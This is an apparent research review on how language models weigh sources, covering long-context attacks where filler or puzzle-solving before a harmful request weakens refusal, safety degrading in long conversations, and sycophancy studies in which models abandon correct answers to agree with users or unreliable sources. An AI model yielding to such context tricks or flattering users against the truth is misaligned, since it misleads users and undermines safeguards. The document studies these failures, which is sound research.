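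The clearest evidence that filler can weaken safety comes from older open models. In *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025) filled the input of Llama and Qwen models with harmful questions and answers, harmless ones, ordinary prose or meaningless text. On the Llama models, harmless exchanges led to more harmful answers than harmful exchanges did. On some models, ordinary prose and meaningless text also led to at least as many. Where meaningless text has the same effect, the reason can't be trust or imitation, because the text contains no good conduct to trust and no compliance to imitate.

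That seems to contradict the dilution that Dai and Patel found, even though both teams tested models of the Llama 3.1 family. The malicious instruction that Kim and colleagues put at the start of the input in these comparisons may explain the difference. Filler may have weakened the models' resistance to that instruction, in which case it would have little effect without one. With a safe instruction, the models mostly resisted, though they weakened somewhat near their maximum length. Harmful answers also didn't increase steadily with length. They became more common at about 500 to 1,000 tokens, then less common, and then more common again near the limit.

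*Chain-of-Thought Hijacking* (2025) reports that the internal signal associated with refusal in Qwen3-14B weakened as harmless puzzle-solving before a harmful request grew from 1,000 to 47,000 tokens.

### What OpenAI has reported about long conversations

Most of these experiments use artificial text, but OpenAI has described a similar problem in ordinary use. In *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025), OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges and that "parts of the model's safety training may degrade" as a conversation grows. In OpenAI's example, ChatGPT might correctly suggest a helpline to a person in crisis at first, but after many messages give an answer that goes against its safeguards.

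OpenAI gave no figures, and its statement doesn't show that length was the cause. People who talk to a chatbot for hours about a crisis differ from those who send one message. Their conversations contain more text, more emotion and more earlier replies for the model to build on. The user may also have established a good record, but nothing in OpenAI's account indicates that this was the reason.

Two later OpenAI announcements reported progress. In October, *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that the company's latest models maintained over 95% reliability in a new set of difficult long conversations. The following May, *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) reported that safe responses in long test conversations had improved by 50% in cases of suicide and self-harm and by 16% in cases of harm to others. OpenAI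 didn't give the starting rates for these improvements or say whether they were relative increases, so the size of the remaining problem is unclear.

In the second announcement, OpenAI also says it trains ChatGPT to notice when earlier signs of distress or harmful intent change the meaning of a later request, and to become more careful. The announcement does not treat good conduct as a reason for less care, though OpenAI does want the model to remain helpful in ordinary conversations. This resembles the reasonable standard for dangerous requests, where bad conduct is strong evidence but good conduct is nearly irrelevant. A model trained this way might respond to a bad record and largely ignore a good one.

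*Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (2026) kept one harmful objective throughout each conversation and scored the assistant and the user separately. The assistant sometimes became less safe even though the pressure on it did not increase and the user's messages became safer. This could mean that the user was earning trust, or that earlier parts of the conversation were still affecting the assistant. The study does not claim that the number of turns alone caused the decline.

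### One user throughout

These experiments disagree partly because their requests differ. A harmless factual question lowered compliance when the user wanted an unsupported opinion but had no clear effect when the user wanted something usable. The starting rate matters too, because compliance has little room to rise from 93% or fall from 4%. Training also has an effect, as the stages of OLMo show. No single number therefore describes the effect of a harmless turn, but the experiments make it unlikely that harmless turns, whatever their content, produce increases as large as those in the escalation studies.

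The conversational experiments leave open whether it matters who is speaking, because in each one the same user makes both the earlier requests and the last one. Yang and colleagues kept the user's words fixed and changed the assistant's replies, which isolated the effect of precedent. None of these studies kept the assistant's replies fixed while changing the user's conduct or identity. Jordan varied the topic of the refused request but not the person who retreated from it.

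According to research that Jordan reviews, the door-in-the-face effect reverses in people when someone new makes the smaller request, unless the first person is still present. The human effect therefore seems to depend on who made the concession. It is unknown whether this is also true of the higher compliance of Opus 5 and the other three Anthropic models, because they might comply more with any smaller request that follows a related refusal, whoever makes it.

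Without such a comparison, even a fall in compliance doesn't rule out earned trust. Suppose a harmless factual exchange lowers compliance by 25 points because it sets a cautious tone, and raises it by 7 because the model trusts the user more. The experimenter would see a fall of 18 points and might conclude that the good record didn't increase trust. If someone new made the last request in the same conversation, only the cautious tone would affect compliance, which would fall by the full 25 points.

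## The view that models weigh claims by how reliable the source appears

A source's record may also affect whether a model accepts the source's claims. If a model treats each statement in its input as evidence and gives more weight to statements from sources that seem reliable, a user's influence should rise after correct statements and fall after incorrect ones. The main rival explanation is that the model agrees with users because its training rewarded agreement. In that case, the record should matter little, since users enjoy agreement whether or not they have been right.

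### Sycophancy as approval-seeking

Developers train chatbots partly on people's ratings of their replies. Raters tend to prefer replies that agree with them, so this training rewards agreement even when the user is mistaken. Models have therefore learned to seek approval at the expense of the truth, according to the older account of sycophancy.

*From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) traces the early evidence to two studies. Perez and colleagues found that larger models more often repeated a user's preferred answer. Sharma and colleagues studied five assistants, looking for replies that matched users' views, deferred to them on factual matters or copied their mistakes. Neither study shows why the models agreed, because in both the model was answering the same person who made the claim.

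### The same claim from different sources

*Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, by Shapira, Cheng and Orgad, offers a different explanation of factual sycophancy, in which a model endorses a false claim that it would otherwise reject, because the user seems to believe it. On this account, the model revises its answer as it does with any new information, but gives the user's word too much weight.

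The researchers tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna and Terra and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 and Opus 5. They took multiple-choice questions that a model had answered correctly and added a sentence endorsing a plausible wrong option. They varied only the source of the endorsement, which could be the user, someone the user had asked, a professor, a textbook, several independent sources or a lookup tool. The credible sources changed the models' answers far more often than the user did, and the user had more influence than the person the user had asked.

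In another test, the user and a second source endorsed different wrong options in the same prompt. Models that changed their answer usually followed whichever source seemed more trustworthy, often by a large margin. Sycophancy alone would have led them to choose the user's option.

The user's greater influence compared with an unnamed acquaintance might still come from a tendency to please the user. To test this, Shapira and colleagues told the models either that the user would see the answer and could respond, or that only an independent grader would see it. The user's false belief moved the answers by about the same amount in both cases. They also checked that the models could identify who would see the answer and use this information when it mattered.

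This is good evidence that the models were not agreeing in order to please an observer. It is weaker evidence about what they learned in training, because a habit of agreeing learned there could persist without an observer. Both prompts also said that only correctness counted, which may have reduced any tendency to please.

### The cost of reducing sycophancy

If deference to users is part of a general tendency to revise answers, a less sycophantic model may also be worse at accepting corrections. Shapira and colleagues tested this by suggesting a wrong answer to half the questions, which the model had first answered correctly, and the right answer to the other half, which it had got wrong.

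Sonnet 5 adopted the user's suggestion 78% of the time and a credible source's 98% of the time. For Opus 5, the figures were 21% and 27%. Opus 5 was much less sycophantic, but it also ignored most suggestions from credible sources, including correct ones.

Opus 5 may have been surer of its answers, in which case any source would move it less. The team therefore also compared each model before and after attempts to make it less sycophantic, using instructions and, on two open models, edits to the internal activity. When a model followed the user less, it generally followed credible sources less too. The correlation between the two drops was 0.87 for the four frontier models and 0.90 for the open ones, where 1 would be a perfect correlation. The drops could still differ in size, so a method could prevent more bad revisions than good ones.

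In a further experiment, the team looked for a shared mechanism inside Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-7B. Using examples in which the models had given way to a user, they found 1,000 parameters, out of billions, that seemed to contribute to giving way but not to ordinary answers, and set them to zero. On new questions, Llama then gave way 38% of the time instead of 57%, while its scores on unrelated tasks stayed about the same. Removing 1,000 random parameters of similar size made almost no difference. The pruned models also responded less to reliable sources, even when those sources were right.

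When the team selected parameters using only examples with reliable sources, about a third of the 1,000 matched the original selection. Repeating the original selection with different examples gave an overlap of 70% to 85%. The two behaviours therefore seem to rely only partly on the same parameters.

Llama's measured updates were also far from reasonable. Before pruning, a user's bare assertion raised the log-odds of a wrong answer by 5.59 on average, multiplying the odds by about 270. By the earlier formula for a four-option question, only a source that is right about 99% of the time deserves that much weight. A source described as reliable multiplied the odds by about 660, only 2.5 times as much as the user did, whereas a listener with a uniform prior would give a source with 90% accuracy nine times as much weight as a stranger.

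After pruning reduced the model's sycophancy, the user's assertion multiplied the odds by about 38 and the reliable source's by about 48. Both figures were much closer to what a listener should allow, but the model now hardly distinguished between the two sources.

### How well the weight matches the stated reliability

A model should give a professor's claims more weight than a stranger's, but doing so is not enough to show that it weighs claims properly. The weight should also rise by roughly the right amount with the source's reliability, and a source that does no better than guessing should have no influence.

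Guo and colleagues measured this on three small models, Qwen 3.5-2B, Gemma 4-E2B and SmolLM3-3B. They asked each model the same four-option questions hundreds of times, with and without a sentence such as "A professor thinks the answer is (X)." In other versions, the opinion came from the user's friend or dog.

An endorsement from any one source raised the log-odds of X by roughly the same amount on average, whether the model had previously chosen X 10% or 90% of the time. A Bayesian listener would respond this way to a source of fixed reliability. The size of the shift is harder to defend. The professor had the most influence, but the friend had about as much as the dog, and on Qwen and Gemma even the dog's opinion multiplied the odds of X by at least seven.

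The team then told Qwen and Gemma how accurate the source was, using nine figures from 0% to 100%. Raising the stated accuracy from 5% to 95% should make an endorsement count 361 times as much, but it counted only 4.3 times as much with Qwen and 1.5 times as much with Gemma. Both models still moved towards X when told the source was right 25% of the time, which is no better than guessing, and even when told it was never right. An endorsement from a malicious actor trying to mislead the model raised the odds of X by about half.

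The models moved away from X when a professor said that the answer was not X, so they did understand a plain denial. Some of the upward shift may therefore come from suggesting an option at all, whoever suggests it. If so, the differences between sources better measure how much reliability counts, and on these two models they were far too small. However, models with two or three billion parameters are tiny by current standards, and Guo and colleagues leave open whether large ones behave the same way.

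They also showed how approval-seeking and excessive updating could be connected. They trained a small network on artificial questions with one informative source and one uninformative source, then rewarded it equally for following either. Afterwards, the network gave substantial weight to the uninformative source, though less than to the informative one. Rewarding agreement could therefore be why a model gives a user's claims too much weight as evidence.

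Larger models vary a great deal. In *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers*, Ravikiran and Vohra (2026) tested four models on 5,000 questions in English and four Indian languages. They added a sentence saying that a source with a stated accuracy had chosen a particular wrong option. The table shows how often the models switched from a correct answer to that option.

| Model | Source right 20% of the time | Source right 50% of the time | Source right 90% of the time |
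|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | 1.3% | 8.8% | 58.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.6% | 2.1% | 20.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 7.4% | 7.0% | 9.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | 27.3% | 28.2% | 25.9% |

These questions have up to ten options, so even a source that is right 20% of the time does better than guessing. With ten options, that source's endorsement of an answer should multiply the odds that the answer is correct by 2.25, compared with 81 for a source that is right 90% of the time. Gemma responded strongly to this difference, while Claude responded only to the highest accuracy figure. Qwen followed the least accurate source as often as the most accurate one, so it seems to have ignored the accuracy figure.

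GPT-5.4's nearly flat response is harder to interpret, because a model that is sure of its answer should keep it. But GPT-5.4 gave up 17% of its correct answers when the wrong option came from "a subject expert", so on some questions the word "expert" changed its answer when a stated accuracy of 90% did not. The expert also had more influence than the 90% source on the other three models. Across all four models, the expert changed 41.1% of correct answers, compared with 12.5% for a majority of people who had seen the question.

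Ravikiran and Vohra caution that none of this establishes over-deference. A reasonable listener might give up a right answer when a highly accurate source disagrees. They also did not measure how confident the models were, and they switched off extended reasoning where possible. In the experiments by Shapira and colleagues, the four newer models followed a source more often as its stated accuracy rose from 20% to 50% and then 90%, so not all models ignore the figure.

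### Advice that contradicts the model

In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) used measurements of confidence to compare models with an ideal Bayesian observer. They mainly tested Gemma 3 12B on two-option questions about the latitude of cities. After the model answered, they showed it an answer attributed to another language model with a stated accuracy between 50% and 100%. They invented this adviser so that they could choose both its answer and its accuracy.

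The researchers estimated Gemma's confidence from the probabilities it gave to the two options, adjusted to match how often it was right. When Gemma could not see its first answer, advice against that answer changed its confidence 2.58 times as much as it would have changed an ideal observer's. Advice in favour changed it 1.095 times as much, which is close to ideal. Gemma therefore overweighted advice mainly when the advice contradicted its first answer.

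With two options, a listener should switch answers only if the adviser's accuracy is higher than the listener's own confidence. An adviser that is right half the time should therefore never change a confident answer. Yet Gemma usually switched on such advice unless its confidence was above 77%. For advisers with 60% and 70% accuracy, the thresholds were 92% and 96%. Gemma did respond to the stated accuracy, but it treated the advisers as much more accurate than they were.

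Gemma changed its answer in 13.1% of cases when it could see that answer, compared with 32.5% when the answer was hidden. After accounting for the effect of seeing the earlier answer, Kumaran and colleagues found that opposing advice still had twice the influence it should have had. In a conversation, a model normally sees its earlier answers, so the two errors can partly cancel out. A model might then change its answers a reasonable number of times overall while still giving the wrong weight to both its own answers and the advice.

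### Sources the model knows from training

Outside experiments, a prompt rarely states a source's accuracy, so a model has to rely on what it already knows about the source. Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues (2026), in *Information Discernment in Large Language Models*, tested this with 132 real news sites that differed in popularity and in their published reliability ratings. They asked 13 models questions with numerical answers, then told the models one of the sites had given a particular figure. The figure was either correct or wrong by up to a factor of three.

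When the same claim came from two different sites, the models made larger revisions for the more reliable one in only 51% to 52% of cases. The size of a revision correlated at 0.03 with the site's reliability and 0.07 with its popularity. Telling two of the models that a web search had confirmed what the site said made little difference.

When asked to rate the sites, the models gave ratings that had a correlation of 0.41 with the published ones. When they rated a site before reconsidering their answer, the size of the revision had a correlation of 0.46 with their own rating, though still only 0.09 with the published rating. So the models had more information about reliability than they normally used, and asking them to rate the site first got them to use more of it.

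Some indifference to the source is reasonable here, because a listener who is sure of a figure should reject a claim three times as large from any newspaper. But this probably doesn't explain all of the indifference, since the models also abandoned many correct answers. Larger and newer models were better at accepting claims that improved their answers, but no better at telling reliable sites from unreliable ones. The newest model in the study was GPT-5, so current models may do better.

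Models rely more on the source of a claim when they have no prior knowledge of the subject. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) gave 13 open models pairs of conflicting facts about invented people, places and organisations, so the models had no prior knowledge to draw on. They attributed each fact to an invented source whose name showed what kind of source it was. The models generally preferred government agencies to newspapers, and preferred both to private individuals and social media users. They also preferred newspapers with more readers and social media accounts with more followers.

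However, repeating a less credible source's claim could make models prefer it, even though repetition adds no independent evidence. Schuster and colleagues reduced this effect by up to 79.2% with additional training, while keeping at least 72.5% of the models' original preferences between sources. This is more encouraging than the pruning result because it suggests training can correct one kind of excessive updating without making a model treat all sources alike.

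### Stated figures and displayed records

In all these experiments, the prompt either stated how reliable the source was or named a source whose standing the model could know or guess from training. None of them required the model to work out reliability from what the source had got right and wrong.

A stated accuracy figure is also just a claim. If a user writes that a source is right 90% of the time, the model has to trust the user, who may be lying. Models seem quite willing to accept such reports. In the experiments by Shapira and colleagues, most models followed an answer that a user attributed to a lookup tool nearly as often as an answer from the tool itself. A model that ignores a stated 90% might be cautious about unverified figures, but that would not explain why GPT-5.4 deferred to an equally unverified "expert".

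Correct answers to hard questions, shown in the conversation, are harder to fake than a stated accuracy rate, and they may also affect models differently. "Many-shot Jailbreaking" shows that models can learn a great deal from examples in a prompt, so a series of correct answers might influence a model that ignores a stated accuracy rate.

### Longer exchanges with one user

A user can build a track record over a long conversation, so a model's growing trust might show up as growing agreement. Models change their positions over long exchanges. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked models about moral dilemmas and safety questions before and after ten rounds of debate with another model. GPT-5's stated beliefs shifted in 54.7% of cases and Claude 4 Sonnet's in 24.9%. When the other model tried to persuade GPT-5 with relevant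 facts, the figure rose to 72.7%.

Neither debater had a track record of being right. Each argued for a position, and a good argument can change a listener's mind no matter who makes it. In the persuasion experiments, stated beliefs also changed mostly in the early rounds, which does not look like slowly accumulating trust. The models' choices of action changed more gradually over the conversation.

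Reading had smaller effects. After reading political texts of up to 80,000 words, GPT-5 changed 13.5% of its stated positions on political questions and Grok 4 changed 27.2%. After doing their own research, GPT-5 changed 1.7% and Grok 4 changed 10.8%. Removing the sentences most relevant to a question did not consistently reduce the effect of reading, so a text's general slant may matter more than any single fact in it. Here too, the models were not responding to a source that had proved reliable.

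Many studies of multi-turn sycophancy have the user keep objecting. In *SPINE* (2026), the user does this for up to 25 turns and adapts each challenge to the model's last reply. This tests resistance to pressure, but repeated objections do not show that the user knows the answer. *FIGS* (2026) criticises some earlier tests for counting every change of answer as sycophancy, including justified ones.

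*Why LLMs Give In* (2026) compared single messages with longer exchanges on medical questions. When the user offered no evidence, the rate of sycophantic answers was 1.99% for single messages and 8.69% for longer exchanges. When the user cited several fake sources, the rate rose to 3.08% for single messages but fell to 5.67% for longer exchanges. If the model gave more weight to better-supported claims, both rates should have risen, unless it recognised the sources as fake. It may have had more opportunity to do so over several turns.

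Models can drift towards disagreement as well as agreement during a conversation. *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (2026) followed 289 conversations over five turns. Models moved from neutral to agreeing with the claim under discussion 76 times and from neutral to disagreeing 63 times, a difference small enough that it could easily be chance.

Personal information has clearer effects. In *MemSyco-Bench* (2026), adding a memory of the user's incorrect belief before a factual question cut DeepSeek-V4-Flash's accuracy from 56.1% to 40.2%. *Recalling Too Well* (Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues, 2026) compared products that store notes about a user with models that receive the original conversation. The notes produced up to 40% more sycophancy. The main cause seems to be that they kept the user's misconceptions but left out the surrounding text that corrected them.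 This is almost the opposite of a deserved good record, because the model loses the evidence that the user was wrong.

*Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2025) is the most realistic study because it used real conversations, collected from 38 people who used a chatbot for two weeks and averaged 90 queries each. The researchers then asked five models for personal advice, with and without a participant's history, and measured how readily the models sided with the person asking. The history was either the full conversation or a short profile of the user.

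Profiles increased agreement by 45% on Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33% on Claude Sonnet 4 and 16% on GPT 4.1 Mini, more than the full conversations did on all three models. A profile omits most of the user's track record, so information about who the user is and what they care about seems a more likely cause than trust earned through that record. On Llama 4 Scout, the full conversation increased agreement by 25% and the profile had no significant effect, but synthetic conversations unrelated to the user also increased agreement by 15%. Neither the conversation nor the profile significantly increased agreement on GPT 5.1, the newest of the five models.

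## Do models learn from a record of right and wrong answers?

Showing a model a source's earlier answers is a different test from describing the source. *Who Do LLMs Trust?* (2026) compared descriptions and, by its own account, did not test whether models learn who is reliable over repeated interactions. Several recent experiments have tested this and found effects ranging from almost none to roughly what probability theory recommends.

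### Peers who were right, then wrong

In *Do as We Do, Not as You Think*, Weng, Chen and Wang (2025) tested 11 models, now old, on 3,299 multiple-choice questions. Each model answered last in a group with six other agents, which all gave the same answer. In one condition, the six gave a wrong answer with no earlier discussion. In another, they first answered five questions correctly and then gave a wrong answer. In a third, they answered the earlier questions wrongly and then gave the right answer. The table shows how often the largest model in each family gave a wrong answer to a question it had answered correctly alone.

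| Model | Peers wrong, no history | Peers wrong after a good record | Peers right after a bad record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 | 39.7% | 28.4% | 66.1% |
| Llama 3 | 14.7% | 44.4% | 69.9% |
| Qwen2 | 28.9% | 30.5% | 30.0% |
| GPT-4o | 24.4% | 37.9% | 26.6% |
| Llama 3.1 | 10.0% | 15.3% | 43.2% |
| Average | 23.5% | 31.3% | 47.2% |

A good record made four of the five models more likely to follow the peers into error, though Qwen2 hardly changed. It made Gemma 2 less likely to do so. The average increase does not by itself show over-trust, because a reasonable listener would also give up more correct answers when peers with a good record disagreed. With four options and a uniform prior on a source's accuracy, the source's endorsement should multiply an answer's odds by 3 if it has no record, and by 18 after five right answers out of five.

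The models' behavior in the last column is harder to defend. Here the peers were right, so a model that erred had rejected an answer that it would have given alone and that all six peers now gave. After five wrong answers out of five, a uniform prior puts a source's reliability at 1/7, and its endorsement of one option in four should halve the odds that the option is right. A listener who was 90% sure of the answer would drop to 82% and keep it. On average, the models abandoned nearly half of the correct answers they would have given alone. That looks like an overreaction, unless they took the six peers for deliberate liars. That suspicion would have some basis, since the peers had agreed on a wrong answer five times in a row.

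Llama 3's error rate also rose with the number of earlier good rounds, from 14.7% with none to 33.9% after one and 44.4% after five. The Beta update moves most at the beginning too, but the mere presence of an earlier discussion may have contributed to the large first increase. Nobody told the models which of the earlier answers were right, and because the six peers always agreed, the experiment can't separate the effect of their record from the pressure of a unanimous group.

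Song, Pala and colleagues (2025) varied the record more finely in *LLMs Can't Handle Peer Pressure*. They recorded a model's own answers to quiz questions, then wrote peers' answers that agreed or disagreed with them. A peer's "trust level" was the share of earlier rounds in which it had agreed with the model. A peer that repeated all the model's answers, including its mistakes, would therefore have had the highest trust level.

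When peers pushed the most plausible wrong option, Qwen2.5-14B kept 67.5% of its correct answers if the peers had never agreed with it before, and 54.0% if they always had. For the least plausible wrong option, the share fell from 73.6% to 51.2%. Earlier agreement also helped somewhat. When the model's own answer was wrong, it accepted 72.5% of correct suggestions with earlier agreement and 67.1% without it.

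Without feedback, a listener has little except its own opinions to judge a source by. If those opinions are usually right, agreement with them is some evidence of accuracy. But the input also contained the model's own earlier answers. At a high trust level, it therefore showed a series of rounds in which the model and its peers had given the same answer. A model that continued this pattern would also match its peers in the last round, so the result is only weak evidence that models learn from a record.

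### The case that models neglect records

The best evidence that models neglect a source's track record comes from *Epistemic Context Learning* (Zhou, Song and colleagues, 2026). Two small models, Qwen 2.5-3B and Llama 3.2-3B, answered mathematics and programming questions with help from two peers. One peer had been right in all five earlier rounds and was right again in the current round, while the other was wrong in all six. The researchers then trained the models by rewarding correct final answers. A model that identified and copied the reliable peer would have scored 100%.

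After training, the team swapped the peers' roles in the last round only, so the peer that had been reliable was wrong and the unreliable one was right. A model that relied entirely on the record would follow the wrong peer every time, and its score would drop sharply. In another test, both peers were wrong.

| Task and model | What peers showed | Usual roles | Roles swapped | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
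| Mathematics, Qwen | Answers only | 73.0% | 62.2% | 5.4% |
| Mathematics, Llama | Answers only | 43.2% | 51.4% | 13.5% |
| Programming, Qwen | Answers only | 75.7% | 67.6% | 12.2% |
| Programming, Llama | Answers only | 59.5% | 51.4% | 5.4% |
| Mathematics, Qwen | Answers and reasoning | 86.5% | 81.1% | 48.7% |
| Mathematics, Llama | Answers and reasoning | 86.5% | 83.8% | 32.4% |
| Programming, Qwen | Answers and reasoning | 86.5% | 89.2% | 32.4% |
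| Programming, Llama | Answers and reasoning | 83.8% | 85.1% | 20.3% |

The swap never lowered the score by more than 11 points, and in three of the eight tests the score went up. All the percentages are consistent with a test of 74 questions, so the largest drop equals eight questions and could partly be chance. The models depended heavily on the peers, as the collapse when both were wrong shows, but they didn't depend on the one with the better record in particular.

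This is a strong case because the record was short, free of errors and perfectly predictive throughout training, and following it would have earned more reward than what the models learned to do instead. It also agrees with results from sources the models already knew. The models that Ashkinaze and colleagues tested made larger revisions for the more reliable of two news sites barely more often than chance.

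This evidence has two weaknesses. First, when peers show their reasoning, checking the argument may be more sensible than considering who made it, although this doesn't apply to the results where peers gave only answers. Second, the history contained the questions and the peers' answers, but not the correct answers. After training without peers, the models solved only 38% to 65% of such questions, so they may not have known which peer had been right. If so, they failed to work out how reliable each peer was, rather than knowing it and ignoring it.

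Zhou and colleagues' remedy, which split the task in two, suggests which failure it was. The model first read only the history and wrote a short profile of each peer's reliability. It then answered the new question using that profile and the peers' new answers, without seeing the history. Before any training, this raised Qwen's score on programming questions with answers only from 50.0% to 75.7%, and Llama's from 37.8% to 63.5%. So the small models could extract something useful from the history when they didn't have to answer a new question at the same time.

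The team also rewarded Qwen for naming the reliable peer in the first stage. With answers only, its score reached 81.1% in mathematics and 89.2% in programming, and with reasoning it reached 100% in both. Using the same reward in a single stage lowered the mathematics score from 73.0% to 62.2%, apparently because Qwen had learned to guess the reliable peer from clues in the current answers.

When asked, frontier models identified the reliable peer more than 85% of the time in a harder version with four peers. Swapping the peers' roles cut the accuracy of Gemini 3 Flash, which used the two-stage procedure, by more than 40 points. The procedure had therefore made Gemini rely on the record, and the model now adopted wrong answers from a formerly reliable peer. Zhou and colleagues warn of this risk when peers later fail or come under an attacker's control. The evidence that models neglect the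 record comes from models with three billion parameters, and it is unclear whether large models would neglect such a record without the procedure.

### Forecasters with recorded results

Guan (2026), in *Whom to Trust About the Unseen*, removed the doubt about scoring by showing models each forecast beside the actual result. Six models read a log from a fictional village in which two people, Oren and Teo, had each made 20 weekly forecasts of the river's level. One had been right in 18 weeks and the other in 10, and Guan varied which name had the better record. The models then rated, from 0 to 100, how likely various claims were when one forecaster or the other endorsed them.

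The table shows how many points more the models gave to a claim when the better forecaster endorsed it.

| Model | New river forecasts | Hidden natural causes | Spiritual causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 41.1 | 18.2 | 1.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 37.8 | 22.7 | −0.1 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 29.8 | 24.5 | 0.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 29.2 | 30.3 | 5.8 |
| GPT-5 | 19.3 | 20.2 | 3.5 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 15.5 | 3.3 | 0.0 |

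All six models used the record for new forecasts, and they chose to consult the better forecaster in at least 96% of trials. This is clear evidence that the models don't generally ignore the record.

The uniform prior provides a probabilistic standard for the ratings, though Guan does not compare them with one. Under that prior, the better forecaster has an expected reliability of 86% and the other has 50%. If a new claim had even odds beforehand, the ratings after their endorsements should therefore differ by 36 points. The differences for Sonnet and Qwen were close to that.

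Other priors allow smaller gaps. With a Beta prior, the gap is

8/(20 + a + b)

because the two records differ by eight right answers. It can't exceed 40 points, and for both the sceptic and the believer from the earlier example it is 27. Haiku and DeepSeek are therefore well within the reasonable range, while Qwen is about a point above the limit. GPT-5's gap would require a prior as firm as 21 earlier forecasts, and Llama's one as firm as 32. That is stubborn for a listener who has never heard of the forecaster. The comparison does assume even odds, however, and if a model already thought one river level much likelier than the other, its gap should be smaller.

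GPT-5 may have underreacted because it miscounted. When Guan asked how many forecasts the better forecaster had got right, GPT-5, running with minimal reasoning, answered 14.25 on average instead of 18. With a uniform prior, a count of 14.25 implies a reliability of 69%. That is 19 points above the other forecaster's 50%, almost exactly the gap that GPT-5 showed. The match could be a coincidence, but it suggests that a model can weigh a record properly and still underreact because it misread the record.

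### How far a record reaches

A record of river forecasts is weaker evidence of a source's accuracy on other subjects, so it should have less influence as the subject changes. Guan tested this with eight events in the village, each with a natural and a spiritual explanation. A recurring fever, for example, came either from conditions in the goat pens or from the spirits of a burial ground. The log contained no information about which explanation was true.

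Five of the models also trusted the better forecaster more on natural causes. If those claims had even odds, the gaps of 18 to 30 points correspond to counting each river forecast as between a twelfth and a third of an answer about causes. That seems generous for someone whose known skill is predicting water levels, but not clearly wrong. The comparison across columns is more informative. GPT-5 and DeepSeek gave the record as much weight for fevers and other hidden causes as for new river forecasts, so they seem to have made no allowance for the change of subject. Llama, by contrast, gave the better forecaster no advantage even on other facts about the same river.

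None of the models extended the record much to spiritual causes. They rated those claims at 7 or lower to begin with, which may explain part of this result but not all of it. If a claim starts at 5% and the listener considers the river record fully relevant, then by the formula for two options, the better forecaster's endorsement should raise the claim to about 25%, while the other's should leave it at 5%. That is a gap of about 20 points. GPT-5 started at 5.1, but its gap was only 3.5 points. Qwen started at zero, where no endorsement could have made a difference.

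Guan checked whether the low starting point was the reason by asking the models to answer as residents of a village where people believe in spirits. Spiritual claims then started between 26 and 63. Haiku, Sonnet and GPT-5 still gave the better forecaster an advantage of only 5 to 9 points on these claims, compared with 25 to 26 on natural ones. The advantage Qwen gave rose to 18 points, slightly more than for natural causes, so the low starting point did explain Qwen's earlier result.

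All six models also gave the better forecaster's record less weight on natural causes, by about 5 to 18 points, when the forecaster said the forecasts came from a river spirit instead of a measuring post. This discount is reasonable, because someone who credits a spirit may well be a worse judge of fevers, even with an identical record. The record itself is unlikely to be luck, since someone guessing would get 18 or more out of 20 right about once in 5,000 attempts. Haiku and Qwen discounted an appeal to intuition about as heavily, which suggests that they were responding to the lack of a method someone could check.

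DeepSeek showed the clearest over-trust. It rated religious claims about the real world, such as claims about God or the afterlife, 31.5 points higher when the better river forecaster endorsed them than when the worse one did. That gap was larger than the one for a new river forecast. The other four models that completed this test showed gaps between −4.4 and 10.7 points. The test used six religious statements and one response per prompt, so the exact figures are uncertain.

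### A record that grows round by round

Arnold, Calvo and colleagues (2026), in *Invisibilization as a Source of Probability Bias in Language Models*, used a game to reproduce the way a record builds up gradually in a conversation. A model had to judge which of two urns a set of coloured chips came from. Another participant, simulated by the researchers, drew chips from the same urn and reported their colours truthfully 80% of the time. The model did not know that figure and had to estimate the reporter's reliability. One version lasted 12 rounds, and after each one the program revealed whether the report had been true and scored the model's estimate.

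GPT-5.6 Luna began at 0.51 and reached 0.76. Arnold and colleagues observe that it followed Laplace's rule of succession, (k + 1)/(n + 2). By the twelfth round, the model has seen 11 results, of which 8.8 are right on average, so the rule gives 0.75. Few results in this literature come as close to the reasonable standard. GPT-5.6 Terra and Sonnet 5 also started low and ended near the true figure. Opus 5 started high, between 0.79 and 0.90 depending on how the prompt described the reporter, and lowered the higher estimates as the results came in.

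The results also overrode judgements based on that description. In a single round without scoring, Luna, at its high reasoning setting, put the reporter's reliability at exactly 0.5, which makes the report uninformative, for 46% of reporters described as Black and 9% of those described as white. When results were revealed over 12 rounds, the gap in estimated reliability between the two groups fell below 0.02 by the last rounds in at least four of the five model configurations.

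Luna revised its estimate in only 2% of 120 sessions in which it was never told whether a report was true and received no score. Each session had 12 rounds. This was correct, because a dozen unverified reports are no evidence of reliability. It is also weak evidence against the idea that a model comes to trust a source through familiarity alone.

People also learn from results. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) found that people who saw the right answer after each question adjusted their reliance on an AI adviser to its accuracy within a few rounds. The study notes that such quick feedback may be rare in ordinary use, because people mostly ask about things they don't know. A model that consults a web page is also looking for something it doesn't know, so it too may rarely find out quickly whether the answer was right.

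The urn game also made the task easier by asking for the reporter's reliability in every round. Zhou and colleagues' first stage did something similar, and the models Ashkinaze and colleagues tested used more of what they knew about a news site after rating it. An explicit question about reliability may prompt a model to use the record. But the question isn't always necessary, because Guan's models used the log when they were rating only the claim.

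### Using a record to make decisions

A model can estimate a source's reliability correctly and still rely on it too much or too little. Chu and Huang (2026), in *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?*, tested this with 324 scenarios in which a model works with an imperfect partner. Each scenario has three successive decisions, such as whether to delegate a job, pay to check the partner's work or help the partner improve. The prompt states how likely the partner is to succeed, what everything costs and how the partner might change, so Chu and Huang could calculate the cheapest choice at each decision, given the evidence so far.

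GPT-5.6 Sol made the best choice at all three stages in 314 of the 324 scenarios (96.9%). The other six models did so in 56.5% to 81.5%.

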